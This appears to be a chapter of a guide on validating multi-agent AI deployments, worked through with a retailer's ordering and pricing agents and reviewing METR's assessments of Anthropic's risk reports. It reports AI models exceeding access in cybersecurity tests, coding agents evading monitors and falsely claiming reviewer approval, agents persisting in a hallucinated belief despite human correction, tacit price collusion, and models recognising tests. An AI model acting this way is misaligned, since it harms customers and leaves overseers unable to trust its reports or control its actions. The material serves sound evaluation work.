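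Most organisations can't use steering, because they rent models through an interface that hides the internals. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason. Without that access, the retailer depends on the developer's figures for the model alone, which don't cover what the model does after reading two other agents' messages.

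## When is the evidence good enough to support a deployment decision?

Each of the retailer's methods has a weakness that using it more won't fix. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend convergent evidence from several methods, collected in stages so that early mistakes do little harm.

### From simulation to monitored deployment

Reid and colleagues describe four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more possible harm than the one before:

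1. Simulation and probing puts the agents in simplified situations that need coordination or a trade-off. The retailer might give its ordering and pricing agents one surge and a few hundred invented customers.
2. Sandboxed testing adds realistic tools, data and limits, but the agents can't affect anything outside the test. Here they would use a copy of the purchasing system that sends no orders.
3. A pilot is a small real deployment with extra controls and closer supervision. The agents might handle one product line, with an employee approving every order.
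4. In full deployment, the organisation monitors known failure modes and keeps some way of discovering unknown ones, such as reports from staff.

Results from each stage should agree with those from the previous one. If the agents rarely raised a price by more than 50% in the sandbox but do so every week in the pilot, the sandbox left something out, and the retailer should find out what before it continues. This is easy to skip when a launch date is close, so before each stage the retailer can write down what it expects and how large a surprise would stop the project. Reid and colleagues see the same conflict in red teaming, and want red teams to be independent of the developers or rewarded for real stress testing.

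The stages don't specify how much evidence is enough, and a pilot can't confirm a low failure rate. With 40 surges a year, a three-month pilot would include about ten. If none of them ended in a harmful order, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be 26%. The pilot is much more useful for checking the simulation's assumptions, such as how far sales fall after a price rise or how often deliveries are late, because these things happen often enough to count.

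### Agreement between methods that share a flaw

Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took this as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. All the agents agreed that the list had existed, though their only source was the first agent's mistake, and they tried to recover it despite people repeatedly telling them there had never been one.

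Risk analysts can make the same error. Suppose the retailer's simulated customers keep buying consoles at $350. The simulation produces few harmful orders, a red team working inside it struggles to cause one, and an LLM judge reads logs in which the stock always sells. All three methods agree because they depend on the same unrealistic customers.

How much a second test adds depends on whether the two tests err independently. Say an acceptable system passes each test 90% of the time, an unacceptable one passes each 30% of the time, and the retailer initially thinks its system is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. If the tests err independently, an acceptable system passes both 81% of the time and an unacceptable one 9% of the time, so two passes raise the probability that the system is acceptable to 90%. If the tests always err together, those pass rates are 90% and 30%, and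 two passes raise the probability to only 75%, the same as one pass would.

Two lines of evidence are independent in this sense if, for a system of a given quality, a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. Nobody can observe that directly, but an analyst can list what each line depends on and look for repeated entries:

| Evidence | Who reacts to the price | Who decides that an order was harmful | Where the situations come from |
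|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated surges | Simulated customers | A program that reads the stock records | The retailer's scenario grid |
| Red teaming in the simulation | Simulated customers | The same program | The red team |
| Experienced buyers who see only orders and prices | The buyers, from experience | The buyers | The retailer's scenario grid |
| Pilot | Real customers | Purchasing records | Whatever happens in those three months |

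The red team's result adds the least to the simulation's because both tests use the same customers and scoring. The buyers' opinions add more, even though buyers are less precise than a program. The pilot shares neither its customers nor its scoring with the simulation, so it is worth running even though it is small.

The retailer can also test whether two methods miss the same faults. Engineers could build 20 versions of the system with known faults, such as a forecast without a price or an agent that ignores late deliveries, and see which faults each method detects. If each method misses six of the 20 and their misses are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have five or six in common, the second method adds little. A small overlap doesn't rule out a shared weakness, because the test covers only faults that somebody thought of.

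### What close supervision hides

Reid and colleagues warn in a footnote that people in a pilot may work more closely with the agents than they will later, which can mask coordination problems. If the agents propose a harmful order in 4% of surges and an employee stops nine out of ten of these, a long enough pilot would show harmful orders in 0.4% of surges. This matches the retailer's simulated rate, so the pilot would seem to confirm the simulation, but the rate would rise to 4% once the employee stopped checking.

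The retailer should therefore count everything the agents propose, not just what the employee approves. The employee's review can still affect those proposals. Rejections become part of the agents' history, and an ordering agent that has had three orders refused may propose smaller ones. The employee may also correct a bad forecast before the other agents read it. To measure these effects, the retailer could let a random half of its small orders through without review and see whether the agents behave differently afterwards.

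The opposite mistake is also possible, because the protection that the retailer measured in the pilot may not last. An employee who knows that the pilot is an experiment probably reads each order carefully, but after 500 sensible orders in a row, the same person may approve the next one without reading it.

### What monitoring misses

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how monitoring can miss failures. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks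 from AI models, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The scan is also weak evidence about failures that don't involve the internet. For the retailer, the easiest lesson to apply is to try sending an order from its supposedly isolated purchasing system before any agent uses it.

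Monitoring also fails when it relies on what the agents report. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A monitor that read only the agents' summaries would have recorded these approvals as real, so the retailer should take approval records directly from the software that grants approvals.

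Rare failures take a long time to appear, even in perfect records. If 4% of surges end in a harmful order, the retailer has a 44% chance of seeing none in its first six months. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing later measurements with those taken at initial deployment. For frequent events such as rejected orders, this comparison can show that the system is getting worse before it causes a large loss.

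### When some of the agents belong to someone else

All of this assumes the retailer controls every agent. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to federated governance, where several organisations' agents share an environment under agreed rules, and to open environments, where no authority governs all the agents. Even within one organisation, failure records are scarce and assessors can't list everything they are approving. Reid and colleagues also note that their recommended controls depend on closing gaps in areas such as multi-agent evaluation, and that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last.

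Suppose one of the retailer's suppliers replaces its salesperson with an agent. The retailer can't choose that agent's model, read its logs or restart it from a saved state. The retailer has to guess how the agent behaves in order to simulate it, and the supplier can make that guess wrong by changing an instruction. An agreement between the two companies could require them to test their agents, disclose changes and share monitoring data. On the open internet, the retailer would have none of this unless the other party had adopted the same voluntary standards.

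The retailer's tests would miss some failures even if every test worked perfectly. Reid and colleagues describe two companies' pricing agents that each see the other raise its price by $1 and learn to keep matching the increases, without being told to collude or exchanging messages. The retailer's system could look successful in the simulation, the pilot and the sales records, because profits would rise and little stock would be left over. The retailer's definition of failure doesn't include the harm to customers, which is easiest to see by looking at both companies' prices together.

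Reputation scores are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence because one agent can register several identities that vouch for each other, which is called a Sybil attack. An agent with four good references may have written all of them itself.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public dispute about this kind of evidence concerns catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research or running copies of itself outside their control. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of such harm from its models was low as of 15 July.

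The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without being noticed. Much of the rest depends on this. Anthropic hadn't observed severe misalignment and treated this as evidence that there was little to observe. That inference is reasonable only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment.

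METR's staff reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

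The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests then find nothing. If the tests would catch such a model 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but any argument from an absence of evidence needs some estimate of the detection rate. METR (2026) had raised a similar point in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment.

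METR and Anthropic both rated the risk as low, but for different reasons, and the difference matters for later models. Good safeguards might still protect the company when it builds a more capable model, but it can no longer rely on limited capability. A reader who saw only the two ratings could easily apply them to the next model, which METR's reasoning doesn't support.

METR gave a separate judgement of the same measurements, so its agreement wasn't a second line of evidence in the sense of the table above. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic sent comments, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism in its own report by listing stronger covert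 capabilities among the ways it might be wrong.

METR later had far more access. In November, it again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So two assessors can agree about the risk but disagree about whether it is time to act. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to that review, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

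Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, isn't independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR published sharp criticism of the risk report, so these ties evidently don't stop it from disagreeing. But people who know each other and read the same research may overlook the same things, and nobody has measured how often that happens here.

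The case has limited relevance to groups of agents. Anthropic's argument is about models that might cause harm because they are misaligned, and it includes no estimate of how often well-behaved agents make decisions that combine badly. METR's main reason for reassurance doesn't apply to the retailer either, because ordering too many consoles takes very little capability. Evaluators of agent groups can still ask, as in this case, what the tests would have shown if the risk had been high.

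### What official texts require

Official guidance covers validity in general terms. Model developers who sign the systemic-risk chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to evaluations with internal validity (the results aren't produced by flaws in the test), external validity and reproducibility. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023), also voluntary, covers any organisation that uses AI. It recommends that organisations demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, take measurements under conditions similar to those of deployment, and record how far the results generalise.

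The retailer could use these as headings for its own argument. But neither text sets a figure for how much evidence is enough, so two companies could follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

### A validity argument for the three agents

Suppose the retailer has fixed the cause of its earlier harmful orders and collected new evidence. It claims that, over the next year, this version of the three agents will propose an order that leaves more than $500,000 of unsold stock in fewer than one surge in 100. Kane's chain of inferences gives the argument its structure:

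| Inference | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Engineers planted 100 overstocks in test records, including goods still on trucks and orders split into small purchases. The program found all of them. | There may be kinds of overstock that nobody thought to plant. |
| Generalisation | The agents proposed 2 harmful orders in 3,000 different simulated surges, drawn in proportion to how often the retailer expects each kind. The 95% upper limit is 0.21%. | The proportions are estimates. |
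| Extrapolation | In a pilot with ten real surges, sales after price rises stayed within the simulated range. Employees stopped 12% of orders, although the simulation had predicted 5%. | A safety factor of 4 raises the upper limit to 0.84%, but that factor comes from forecasts about single chat replies. |

The strongest objection is that nearly all the evidence about rare failures comes from one simulation, which the agents may have recognised as a test. If they recognised 90% of the surges as tests and never failed in those, both failures came from the other 300 surges. The upper limit on the failure rate in surges that the agents believe to be real would then be 2.1%, and the claim would not hold even without a safety factor. The retailer can make its simulation more realistic and compare the agents' proposals there with those in the pilot, but ten real surges are too few to show whether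 the agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

If this objection is wrong, the true rate is probably between the observed 0.07% and the cautious 0.84%. Both figures are below 1%, so the evidence supports the claim, but that doesn't mean the agents can work without human review. Suppose review prevents 90% of the loss and, as before, a harmful order costs $2 million, there are 40 surges a year and review costs $100,000 a year. Review then pays for itself whenever the failure rate is above about 0.14%, so the 1% limit was much too high for this decision.

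The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. If the rate is 0.84% and the retailer ends review, it loses about $505,000 a year more than it would have with review. If the rate is 0.07% and the retailer keeps review, it wastes about $52,000 a year. In general, if approving a bad system costs L and refusing a good one costs B, approval is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is bad is below

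B / (B + L).

Here that is about 9%. The retailer can't be that confident, because its safety factor comes from another kind of system and the question about test recognition is still unanswered.

Refusing to end human approval can cost much more than the reviewer's salary. If waiting for approval lost the retailer $15,000 of profit in each surge, review would cost $700,000 a year in total, and ending it would be cheaper even at a failure rate of 0.84%. An organisation that counts only the harm from systems it wrongly approves will reject some systems it should have used. Average costs are a poor guide when a single failure could bankrupt the company, as with the contract that the retailer couldn't pay for. In that case, the retailer should keep human approval even if doing so loses money on average.

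The retailer could let the agents order up to $50,000 of any product a week without review and have a person approve anything above that. Because the limit applies to the weekly total, the agents can't avoid it by splitting orders. Unreviewed purchases of one product would take at least ten weeks to reach $500,000, by which time somebody should have noticed the excess stock. This policy is easier to justify than ending all review, because it depends much less on whether the failure rate is 0.07% or 0.84%.

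The argument applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions. If the retailer changes the model, rewords an instruction, adds a tool or raises the spending limit, it needs to repeat the relevant tests before relying on the argument again. The argument should also have an expiry date. In its June progress report, METR (2026) similarly calls periodic assessment of a whole AI company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at release. If a supplier starts answering through its own agent, the retailer needs a new argument even if it has changed nothing itself.
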